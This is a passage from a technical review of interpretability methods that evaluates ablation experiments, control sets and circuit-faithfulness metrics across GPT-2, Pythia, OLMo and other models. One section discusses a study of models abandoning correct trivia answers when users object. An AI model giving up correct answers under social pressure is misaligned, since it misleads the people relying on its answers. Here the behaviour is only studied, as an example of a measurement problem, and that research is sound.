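where P is the position embedding matrix and E the token embedding matrix. The reasoning is that induction depends on position, because the head has to attend to the token after an earlier match, while deleting directions full of token content would damage every kind of prediction. The ratio matters a great deal. In Pythia-160m, deleting the top two eigenvectors regardless of position destroyed 46% of the induction gain, compared with 95.8% for the two that the ratio selected.

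Pythia models use rotary embeddings and have no position embedding matrix. Wang estimates a substitute by running each model on 32 sequences of random tokens, averaging the middle-layer stream at each position, and subtracting the overall average. The candidate directions still come from the weights alone, but in these models the final choice among them also depends on activations.

The table compares this plane with three others. Activation PCA uses the two directions along which the middle-layer stream varies most on ordinary text. The outlier plane uses the two coordinates with the largest typical activations. Positional PCA uses the top two directions of the position matrix. Each cell gives the percentage of the induction gain destroyed, then the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

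| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Positional PCA | Outlier coordinates | Activation PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 / 1.6 | 31.3 / 0.4 | 57.5 / 4.2 | 87.4 / 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 / 3.4 | 2.3 / 0.1 | 71.2 / 5.1 | 88.5 / 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 / 1.3 | 2.0 / 0.0 | −19.0 / 1.8 | 86.6 / 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8 / 8.1 | 32.1 / 4.2 | 35.4 / 2.4 | 42.0 / 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 / 9.7 | 87.9 / 6.5 | 83.5 / 6.9 | 78.0 / 7.2 |
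| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 / 8.6 | 68.1 / 9.3 | 36.5 / 8.4 | 84.5 / 8.2 |

Deleting a random plane destroyed at most 3.0% of the gain in these models and raised the text loss by at most 0.2 nats. Wang leaves out GPT-Neo, where deleting even a random plane destroyed 60–98% of the gain.

The evidence is best in GPT-2 small. Removing Wang's plane barely changed the loss on the first block of random tokens (12.56 to 12.84) but raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.25 to 11.89, which shows that the model had stopped copying. Removing the activation PCA directions raised the first-block loss to 18.40, which shows that much of their effect was general damage. In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the PCA directions eliminated slightly more of the gain from repetition than removing Wang's plane did, but it did more than twice as much damage on ordinary text.

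Still, a rise of 1.6 nats makes perplexity, the exponential of the loss, about five times as high. Freezing the community of 30 heads in the same model destroyed a little more of the gain but raised the text loss by only 0.51 nats. The plane is therefore considerably less selective than that set of heads, even in its best case.

In the Pythia models, the deletion shows no selectivity. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and a rise of 8 to 10 nats brings a model near or past that level. A model that can barely predict ordinary text will probably fail at copying too, whatever the deleted directions did. The first-block loss also rose by 2.8–4.0 nats. Deleting a third and fourth direction destroyed another 12–14 percentage points of the gain in Pythia-2.8B and almost nothing more in the other two models, while the text loss kept rising in all three.

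The negative entry for GPT-2 large shows that the induction gain can be misleading. Deleting the outlier coordinates raised the first-block loss from 12.54 to 15.08, but the second-block loss only from 0.26 to 0.46. The difference between the two losses grew, although the model had not become better at copying.

Wang's plane differs from the activation-PCA and outlier planes in every model. Two planes coincide when both of their principal cosines are 1, but the second principal cosine between Wang's plane and either of the others never exceeds 0.35. Wang's plane therefore contains a direction that those planes mostly lack. Because Wang deletes both directions of the plane together, the ablation doesn't show whether that direction is the one induction needs.

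Random planes are also a weak control here. A random plane in Pythia-6.9B contains on average 2/4,096, or 0.05%, of the stream's variance, so deleting it should have almost no effect. In trained models, a few directions contain far more variance than that. The comparison therefore can't distinguish whether induction depends on this plane in particular or the model depends on any high-variance plane. Activation PCA is a stricter control, and deleting Wang's plane doesn't consistently destroy a larger share of the gain than deleting the PCA plane does.

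A fairer control removes the same amount from other directions. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) uses this control on weight updates during training. One version of the experiment removes the part of each update that lies along the three leading singular directions of the query or key matrix. The control removes an equally large part from outside those directions, and both the experiment and the control rescale what remains to the update's original size. For activations, the equivalent would be to remove other directions with the same total variance.

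Some of the damage may also come from the replacement value. Deleting the plane sets both components to zero, which removes their averages too. Wang instead replaces an ablated head's output with its average, because later components rely on that average and zeroing it would exaggerate the head's importance.

### Removing a direction from one group of writers

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) give an example of a much narrower test in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. They noticed five heads in GPT-2 small, four in layer 1 and one in layer 2, whose output varies strongly with the position of the current token. A linear function of the position embedding explains between 61% and 67% of the variance in each head's output for a given token.

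Three of these heads attend mostly to the start-of-text token, whose value vector is the same whatever the current position. They can still write information about position because their attention weight on that token changes with position. In head 3 of layer 1, this weight is almost exactly a function of the position embedding (R² = 0.996), so the head writes a fixed vector scaled by a coefficient that depends on position.

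Adler and colleagues found that the five heads make a second copy of the position, mostly in new directions, rather than just amplifying the position signal that the embedding already puts in the stream. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the variance of the embedding's signal, but only 0.2–18.8% of the variance of each head's position-related output lies in those ten.

To test whether the model uses the copy, the researchers found a 20-dimensional subspace that holds 88% of the variance of the five heads' combined output. They removed this subspace only from those heads' outputs, so the embedding's signal stayed in the residual stream.

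| Intervention | Rise in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| Subspace removed from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| Same subspace removed from the other layer-1 heads | 0.0003 |
| Random 20-dimensional subspace removed | 0.0011 |

The effect is 38 times that of the other layer-1 heads and about 11 times that of the random subspace. The paper describes it as 38 times that of the controls, without limiting this ratio to the other layer-1 heads.

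This removal tests what one group of components writes to a subspace, and the original position signal evidently can't fully replace it. The loss rose most on tokens inside numbers (0.028 nats) and hardly at all on punctuation (0.002 nats). Attention patterns changed mainly in layer 2, which suggests that the main components reading the signal are there. Confirming this would require removing the signal from the inputs of the layer-2 heads alone.

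The effect is small, equivalent to a 1.2% rise in perplexity, and neither control removes as much as the main intervention. The other layer-1 heads write little into this subspace, and a random subspace contains little of any signal. Since the chosen subspace contains most of the variation in the five heads' output, removing it is also close to ablating the heads entirely. The result is strong evidence that the heads' output matters, but weaker evidence that these 20 dimensions matter more than the rest of that output.

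### One direction that links successive answers

After answering one question about chess, a model will answer the next one differently. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) traced this effect to a single direction in each of 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

Each test conversation asks two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". Armstrong fixes the model's first answer as Yes or No and measures the log-odds of Yes on the second. The coupling is the difference between the two cases:

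coupling = log-odds after Yes − log-odds after No

It is positive if the first answer shifts the second in the same direction, but can also be negative. The two conversations differ in one token, so that token must cause any difference.

Armstrong takes the stream vector at the position of the first answer when that answer is Yes, and subtracts the vector when it is No. Averaging these differences over questions gives one shared direction per layer. Armstrong estimates the directions on half of the topics and tests them on the other half. The ablation replaces the stream's component along the shared direction with its average on ordinary text. It does this at every position, across a band of layers where later tokens get information from the first answer.

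Removing the direction left at most 17% of the coupling in every model. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction left between 75% and 106%. The result held equally well whether the model was unsure or nearly certain about the second question.

Removing the direction only at the answer token in a single layer was much less effective, leaving 16–88% of the coupling. By that layer, part of the answer had already reached later positions. Removing each question's own difference vector at the answer token in every layer left no coupling, but this was guaranteed because the removal makes the two conversations identical. Armstrong uses this test to check the code.

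The main ablation removes the direction both at the tokens of the first answer, where the model writes it, and at the tokens of the second question, where the model uses it. This shows that the coupling depends on the direction, but not which heads read it. These heads differ between models. Patching the ten highest-ranked heads reproduced all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28–40% of it in the two with 70 billion parameters or more.

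The side effects depended heavily on the first token and had little to do with the channel under test. With the ablation at every position, perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but it rose by 81% in Qwen3-32B and became 15 times as high in Gemma-2-27B. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token, which then acts as an attention sink, and have a few enormous activations there. When Armstrong ablated every position except the first, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and the coupling stayed as low as it was with the full ablation.

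Narrowing the band of layers or weakening the ablation didn't help in the same way, because it restored some of the coupling. The best predictor of the damage from the ablation was how closely the shared direction lined up with the first principal component of activations on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73).

Wang's deletion in the Pythia models also covers the first token, so part of the 8–10 nat effect may have the same cause. Repeating the deletion with that token left intact would be an easy check. Alignment with the main activation directions probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the plane whose deletion has the largest effect, in Pythia-2.8B, is among the least aligned with them.

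Because perplexity doesn't capture every side effect, Armstrong also asked each question without any earlier answer and checked whether the ablation flipped the model's yes-or-no answer. When the ablation spared the first token, 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their answers, but Qwen3-4B kept 66% and Qwen3-1.7B kept 60%. In those two, the direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no, so removing it would reduce the coupling partly by disturbing how the model answers any question. The evidence that the direction mainly carries the previous answer is much stronger in the other models.

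### A weaker case and its negative controls

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind a related behaviour. When a user objects to a model's correct answer to a trivia question, the model sometimes switches to a wrong one, which they call a flip. They took the average difference in the stream between flips and cases where the model kept its answer. They compared cases only within the same question, so that the direction wouldn't simply separate hard questions from easy ones.

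Before running any ablation, they required the direction to predict flips on questions it had not been fitted to. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher than a randomly chosen hold, where 0.5 is chance. They set the threshold at 0.70 in advance and also required the score to beat a baseline with shuffled labels. They then removed the direction at every layer.

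| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 (fails) | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 (passes) | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 (passes) | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction in Qwen2.5-7B reduced flips from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of roughly a quarter. Most of the behaviour must therefore depend on something else or arise through another route once the direction is gone.

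Aamir and Bin Adil use the failed direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as a negative control, to show that removing a direction doesn't disturb behaviour in general. The control is loose because the interval for that model includes −4.8, so the result can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The two models may also tolerate interventions differently. Removing several other directions of similar variance from Qwen2.5-7B would be a closer comparison. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative, since its interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points even though the direction had passed the test. The researchers suggest that a direction's predictive score indicates whether removing it will matter, but three models are too few to establish that.

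With effects this small, details of the measurement can change the result. Aamir and Bin Adil found that running the same model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed the outcome of about one conversation in ten, so they used 32-bit throughout. In the five models that Armstrong ran with both 4-bit and 16-bit weights, the share of the coupling left after ablation differed by at most 0.03. The difference was probably small because that share is calculated from a continuous score over many pairs of questions, whereas in the conversations one changed word can turn a hold into a flip.

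The software used to edit activations can also distort the results. In Llama-3.1-8B, it made 13% of responses degenerate into repetition, compared with under 1% when ordinary software ran the same weights. Comparing an ablated run in the editing software with an intact run in ordinary software would have mixed this fault with the effect of the ablation. Aamir and Bin Adil used the editing software for both runs, and repetition was equally common in each. Because the ablation can also change the model's first answer, they counted only questions that the model answered correctly in both runs.

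The results also depend on how researchers score the responses, because some models withdraw a correct answer without giving another. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, emotional objections caused fewer flips than plain ones (odds ratio 0.41), but more when withdrawn answers were also counted (odds ratio 1.47). However, between 50% and 99% of the apparent withdrawals, depending on the model, were only replies to the objection's framing. For example, models told that their friends disagreed often replied that they had no friends.

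When Aamir and Bin Adil scanned all 784 heads of Qwen2.5-7B for a direction, the best head had an AUROC of 0.840, above the 0.821 threshold that corrects for searching so many heads. But they had also kept a rule from their scan of layers, which required each head to exceed its own shuffled average by two standard deviations. This head's shuffled scores varied so widely that it needed an AUROC of 0.924 to meet that rule. It therefore failed the combined test, and they recommend dropping the two-standard-deviation rule in scans of this kind.

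## What must an ablation result be compared with?

If accuracy falls by ten points when someone removes a head, the head may have helped with the task. It's also possible that removing any other head in that layer would have lowered accuracy as much, that the model became worse at everything, or that the code didn't remove the head at all. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang checked for each of these problems in GPT-2 small.

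### Did the code remove the right thing?

In each layer of GPT-2 small, 12 heads produce 64 numbers each. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by an output matrix, and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers in the list come from head 0, but every number in the result mixes contributions from all 12 heads.

Huang found existing code that zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication, which removed a slice of every head's output and left most of the intended head's output in place. This mistake is easy to make because the simplest place to attach a hook (a function that edits activations during a run) is the output of the whole attention block. On a copying task, the effects the code measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of ablating them correctly, and the two lists of the five most important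 heads didn't overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again didn't overlap.

The faulty code still ranks the heads, so nothing looks wrong. One can catch the mistake by inspecting the 768 numbers before the multiplication, because a correct ablation sets exactly 64 of them to zero and the faulty code changes none.

### Accuracy near 0% and 100%

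Each of Huang's copying prompts contains four common words, a full stop, and the first three words again, so the correct next word is the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of them right. Huang's unrelated task was simple sums, on which the model scores 0.0%.

Accuracy on the sums is already zero, so it can't show damage from an ablation. When accuracy is near 100%, it will show severe damage, but an ablation can also make the right word much less probable without changing which word is most probable. The log-probability of the right answer avoids both problems. It averages −0.83 nats on the copying task and −7.44 on the sums, and it can rise or fall on both.

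Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found a ceiling effect in OLMo 1B. On a task where the answer must be a later year than the one in the prompt, the model scores 99.6%. Removing five heads that attend to the year in the prompt lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it reduced the lead of valid years over invalid ones by 1.98 logits, from about 5.0.

Accuracy can also miss an effect when the score is well below 100%. OLMoE, a related model, completes 58.6% of IOI prompts with the right name, and in most of its errors another word outranks both names. When Xu removed five heads that attend to the repeated name, accuracy barely changed, but the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

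### Comparing the heads with random heads

The heads with the largest effects on a set of prompts may owe some of their rank to luck. Huang therefore selected the top five heads on half of the 200 copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. One control consisted of 1,000 random sets of five heads. Another consisted of 1,000 sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, but with none of the selected heads. The p-value is

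p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of control sets and k is how many of them had at least as large an effect as the selected heads. Adding 1 to both numbers prevents a finite number of controls from ever giving p = 0.

Huang also subtracted the heads' effect on the sums from their effect on copying, to check whether the heads matter specifically for copying. Effects in the table are average falls in log-probability, in nats.

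| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selected heads, effect on copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, effect on copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers, effect on copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus sums | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus sums | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for copying minus sums | 0.078 | 0.001 |

In both models, none of the 1,000 sets in either control matched the selected heads' effect on copying, so p = 0.001. In GPT-2 small, however, the top five heads from one half of the prompts were nearly certain to beat random heads on the other half, because the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both (rank correlation 0.974). The comparison shows that the effects are reproducible, but not that the five heads share a function. Each effect is also an average over single-head ablations, which would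 miss heads that matter only together, such as most of the 25 that fed the induction heads in Wang's community.

The specificity comparison is harder to pass, and the heads in GPT-2 small failed it. Removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by an average of 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of the effect on copying. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, having decided in advance to report the result whatever it was. The difference between the two effects shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the heads did have a specific effect.

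Sums are a poor comparison task, though, because the model can't do them. A change in the log-probability of the right sum may not reflect damage to arithmetic. A task the model performs well would show more clearly whether the heads matter only for copying or for prediction in general.

### A ladder of causal claims

Huang ranks claims about components by how much evidence each one needs. The examples here come from Huang's study and the experiments in earlier sections.

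| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | Two quantities rise and fall together | Strongly coupled neuron pairs in GPT-2 small, whose activations have a median absolute correlation of 0.31 |
| Decodability | A classifier can read some information from an activation | A direction in Llama-3.1-8B that predicts whether the model will abandon a correct answer, although removing it doesn't make this rarer |
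| Intervention effect | Removing the component changes behaviour more than removing matched controls | The five selected heads in GPT-2 small |
| Specific causal contribution | The effect is larger on this behaviour than on others | The five selected heads in DistilGPT2, with sums as the only comparison |
| Mechanistic role | Experiments show what the component computes and how others use it | The inhibition channel, where changing one number moves a name mover's attention from one name to the other |

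Ablating a head with good controls can show at most that the head makes a specific causal contribution. To establish its mechanistic role, researchers must change what the head writes and predict the result, so they test channels by steering and patching as well as by removing them.

### Testing a cluster of heads

Grouping heads that are active on the same inputs is cheap, and it is tempting to call such a group a circuit. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, asked how often the label would be right. Heads can be active together for at least three reasons:

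- They carry out a function together.
- They all respond to something earlier in the model, such as the same position, but contribute little to the output.
- They all add a similar bias that the rest of the network compensates for, so removing them might even help.

Only heads that carry out a function together should do clear damage when someone removes them. Xu calls the check for this a closure test:

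1. Run the model on 2,000 examples and record each head's largest attention weight at one position. A high value means that the head is focused on a single token.
2. Mark each head as "on" for the half of the examples where this weight is above its own median.
3. Estimate how strongly each pair of heads goes together when the states of all other heads are held fixed, and cluster the heads by these strengths.
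4. Zero all the heads in one cluster, and compare the damage with that from five random sets of equal size.

A cluster passes if removing it raises the loss and lowers both the accuracy and the logit of the correct token, and at least one of these three changes is well outside the range of the controls. The clustering uses no labels, but Xu chose the number of clusters and which one to test partly by how well they matched known types such as previous-token heads.

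Xu ran the test on two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, using both synthetic induction prompts and natural text. The z-scores compare each change with the five controls.

| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Change in loss, controls | z, loss | z, accuracy | z, right token's logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
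| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.1 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 2.0 | −9.9 | −52.5 |

Xu counts all four as passes, but the 25-head cluster as only a weak one. The five-head cluster lies entirely in layer 0 of OLMo, and removing it did slightly more damage than removing all 16 heads in that layer. On natural text, removing ten heads from layers 0 and 1 reduced OLMo's accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%.

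### A cluster that fails

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. On natural text, clustering OLMoE's attention heads did not recover the known head types. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, and is 0 at chance and 1 for identical groupings. Between the clusters and the known head types, it was 0.006 for OLMoE, 0.199 for OLMo and 0.350 for Pythia.

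Xu suspected that the heads group differently depending on which experts are active, so pooling all the text would hide the pattern. Xu divided the 2,000 examples into four strata by their routing and clustered the heads separately in each. Agreement rose to 0.191 in the largest stratum, which had 637 examples. Because the best of four scores could be high by luck, Xu also divided the examples at random ten times. The best scores from these random divisions averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151. The score of 0.191 is 3.05 standard deviations above that average.

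Despite this statistical check, the cluster failed the closure test. Removing a circuit that serves this kind of text should raise the loss, mostly inside the stratum. Removing the cluster's 22 heads instead lowered the loss by 0.647 nats inside the stratum and 1.245 outside it. Removing random sets of heads also lowered the loss, but only by 0.075 nats inside and 0.198 outside.

Xu concludes that the heads mostly contribute noise, and less of it on text with stereotyped routing. Another possibility is that OLMoE is overconfident at these positions. Its loss outside the stratum is very high, at 7.65 nats, and any disruption that reduces a model's confidence in wrong answers can lower its loss. Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 1.7 points inside the stratum and rising by 1.2 outside it, which fits this explanation at least as well as Xu's.

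The failure is also weaker evidence about the routing signal than it first appears. The signal was an agreement between clusters and known head types, but only 2 of the 22 heads that Xu removed had a known type, so the heads responsible for the agreement may have been in another cluster.

### How much can five controls show?

Five random sets give only a rough estimate of how much random sets vary. If their effects follow a normal distribution, then 5% of the time a sixth random set would fall more than about 3 estimated standard deviations from the mean. None of the z-scores in the two synthetic tests is that large. With five controls, the smallest p-value Huang's formula can give is 1/6, or about 0.17.

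The very large z-scores, by contrast, may be overstated. The true standard deviation could easily be nearly three times the estimate, so a z-score of 36 might really be 13. More importantly, a z-score depends as much on how tightly the controls cluster as on what the heads do. OLMo's z-score for loss is twenty times higher on natural text than on synthetic prompts, even though the loss rose by less. Xu makes this point too, and treats the two effects as comparable in size.

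The controls on natural text were also poorly matched. Xu drew them from all heads outside the cluster, but the clusters lie in layers 0 and 1 of OLMo and layers 0 to 3 of Pythia. Early heads can matter far more than late ones, so the comparison can't show whether ablating almost any other early heads would have done as much damage.

On the synthetic prompts, the intact models performed close to the floor. OLMo got 1% of them right, and removing the cluster reduced this to 0.25%, from 20 correct answers to 5. The intact models' losses were 9.5 nats for OLMo and 9.9 for Pythia, not far below the 10.8 of uniform guessing. The clusters can't be performing successful induction on these prompts, because neither intact model was managing it.

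Xu treats the logit of the right token as the most reliable of the three measures, but it can mislead because only differences between logits affect probabilities. The loss is

loss = log Σ exp(logits) − logit of the right token

In the natural-text test on Pythia, ablating the heads lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. The loss is the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the right token's logit, so the log-sum-exp must have fallen by 2.95, which means the logits of competing tokens fell almost as much as the right one's. Xu takes the gap between the two measures as a sign that later layers partly rebuild what the heads had provided. However, a shift shared by nearly all logits would produce the same gap without any rebuilding. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

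The same problem appears in OLMoE, where the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 inside the stratum. By Xu's criteria, a fall indicates damage, although the paper lists this one as an effect in the wrong direction. Since the loss also fell, the correct token became more probable on average. The correct token's lead over specific competitors would have been a safer measure.

### Attention patterns and function during training

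Researchers often identify a head by where it attends. Xu used checkpoints to test whether a head's attention pattern appears at the same time as its importance to the model. At each checkpoint, Xu removed the heads that have a given type at the end of training. The pattern score compares a head's attention to its typical target with its attention to other positions, and a head needs a score of 30 to count as that type.

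| Model and tokens seen | Type at the end of training | Pattern score | z, loss | z, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, almost none | Attends to first token | 1.3 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Attends to previous token | 74 | −5.4 | +1.4 |
| Pythia, 2 billion | Attends to first token | 3.1 | +2.6 | −1.9 |
| OLMo, 2 billion | Attends to first token | 0.6 | +0.4 | −6.1 |
| OLMoE, 20 billion | Attends to first token | 4.6 | +2.4 | −8.4 |

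After a billion tokens of training, Pythia's previous-token heads had a sharp pattern, but removing them lowered the loss and left accuracy unchanged. In OLMo, heads that later attended to the first token mattered for accuracy before they showed that pattern. So either an attention pattern or an effect on accuracy can appear without the other.

Previous-token heads may become useful only when a later head learns to read what they write. If so, the pattern indicates that they are writing to a channel that no later head reads yet. The early importance of the first-token heads is harder to interpret, because the ablation doesn't show what they were doing at that stage. They may have had a different function earlier in training. The exact timing is also uncertain, because there were five controls per checkpoint.

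The checkpoint from almost the start of training is itself a useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A method that finds a circuit in an untrained network can't be trusted to find one in a trained network. Xu's test gave no clear effect at the early checkpoint.

### Which controls are fair?

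In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu compared the selected heads in each test with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. On the task about years, removing five selected heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing the random sets did not lower it.

The same kind of control was much less informative on a task that asks for the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week. In OLMo, the five selected heads were all in layer 0, and removing them lowered the score by 81 points. Removing random sets from layer 0 lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so removing any five heads there would have done most of the damage. In Pythia, removing the selected heads lowered the score by 38 points and removing random sets from the same layers lowered it by an average of 21.0, but the effects of individual random sets ranged from a gain of 1 point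 to a loss of 73. Presumably a few other heads in those layers matter a great deal, and a random set does serious damage whenever it includes one. The average doesn't show this, so a study needs to report the spread.

A selected set of heads can also harm the task. In one test, the prompt gives two people's home cities and then asks for one of the cities again. Xu picked five heads in Pythia that attend to the right city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them also helped. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output was interfering with the answer. When Xu excluded heads of that type, the new top five included only one of the original heads, and removing this set lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The exclusion did not work in OLMo, where heads that mainly attend to the first token were the ones supporting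 the task, so Xu recommends testing every selected head individually.

In Xu's baseline, GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured 99.3% with very similar sentences. The prompts or the code must differ somehow, and Xu's other IOI results are less certain until someone explains the difference.

Two ablations can match in the number and placement of the components they remove and still differ in how much they damage the model overall. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing the parameters several languages share raised perplexity enormously. It proposes varying the amount removed and comparing the result with other removals that harm general language modelling equally. These controls would be a good test of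 Wang's two-dimensional plane in the Pythia models, where deleting it also ruined predictions on ordinary text.

### The score of a circuit depends on how one measures it

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping it and ablating everything else. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.

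Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated this score with small changes to the method. Depending on the combination of choices, the result could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. The choices they varied included:

- whether to ablate whole heads outside the circuit or every connection outside it
- whether to insert averages or values from another prompt
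- whether to ablate at every token position or keep each part of the circuit only at the positions where it is supposed to act

The combination closest to the original hypothesis, with separate connections and specific positions, gave a median well above 100% of the full model's lead. A circuit with a larger lead than the full model is missing something that normally reduces the lead.

The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the full model's gives 100%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. For the IOI circuit, dividing on each prompt first gave a substantially higher score than the original method.

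It also produced individual scores of tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that such extremes are mostly harmless, because they tend to occur where the full model's effect is small. If the model's lead is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000% even though the two leads differ by less than one logit. This explains the outliers better than the ordinary variation, since Miller and colleagues found differences of up to 50 percentage points between the upper and lower quartiles.

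Some of these disagreements have no correct answer, because which connections a circuit needs depends on the ablation used. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. The circuit can therefore do without that connection if ablation swaps in values from another input, but not if ablation sets the values to zero, which destroys the information. An earlier study tested three search algorithms that all swap values between inputs, but it compared their results with the circuit that is correct under zeroing, and all three appeared to make mistakes. All three were perfect when compared with the circuit that is correct under swapping.

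A circuit found with one kind of ablation can fail completely with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing Python documentation, found by swapping values between prompts. When averages replaced the swapped values, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing both the replacement value and the way of combining scores across prompts produced a very different circuit for comparing numbers in a Llama model. Its overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086, where 1 means that two circuits are identical.

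The replacement value seems to matter less when only a small part of the model is removed. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits of heads and MLP blocks from five models, once by zeroing them and once by inserting averages. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Circuit Condensation* also found that results were more sensitive to the replacement value when more connections were ablated. But the ranking of single heads can depend on the value. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the AUROC for identifying the IOI circuit's backup heads by their individual effects ranged from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with averages.

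### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even if the circuit includes only one of those connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this raises a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. This matters for research on channels because an evaluation that keeps all of a head's connections doesn't test which ones are important.

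Researchers searched for circuits in five Pythia models on a copying task, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed set. Three searches for each model and token set gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but circuits from one band generally worked on the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also gave different circuits. The search apparently picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, so differences between the circuits for rare and common tokens may not reflect different mechanisms.

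To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different components, and the tests correctly found two mechanisms.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for matching verbs with subjects fall into two groups according to the wording of the prompt, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that there may be no single circuit that explains how a model performs a task. That may be right, but low overlap alone doesn't prove it; one would also have to run each group's circuits on the other group's prompts.

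### Is a circuit consistent, and does it belong to one task?

Li and Subramani measured whether circuits are consistent and specific, which removing a circuit doesn't establish on its own. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from one example to the next, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. They tested six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

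They estimated each part's effect with two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and relevance patching. An example's circuit was the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects, and a task's circuit was the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. In the table, reuse is the median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus the accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed, in percentage points.

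| Parts of the circuit | Estimation method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 |

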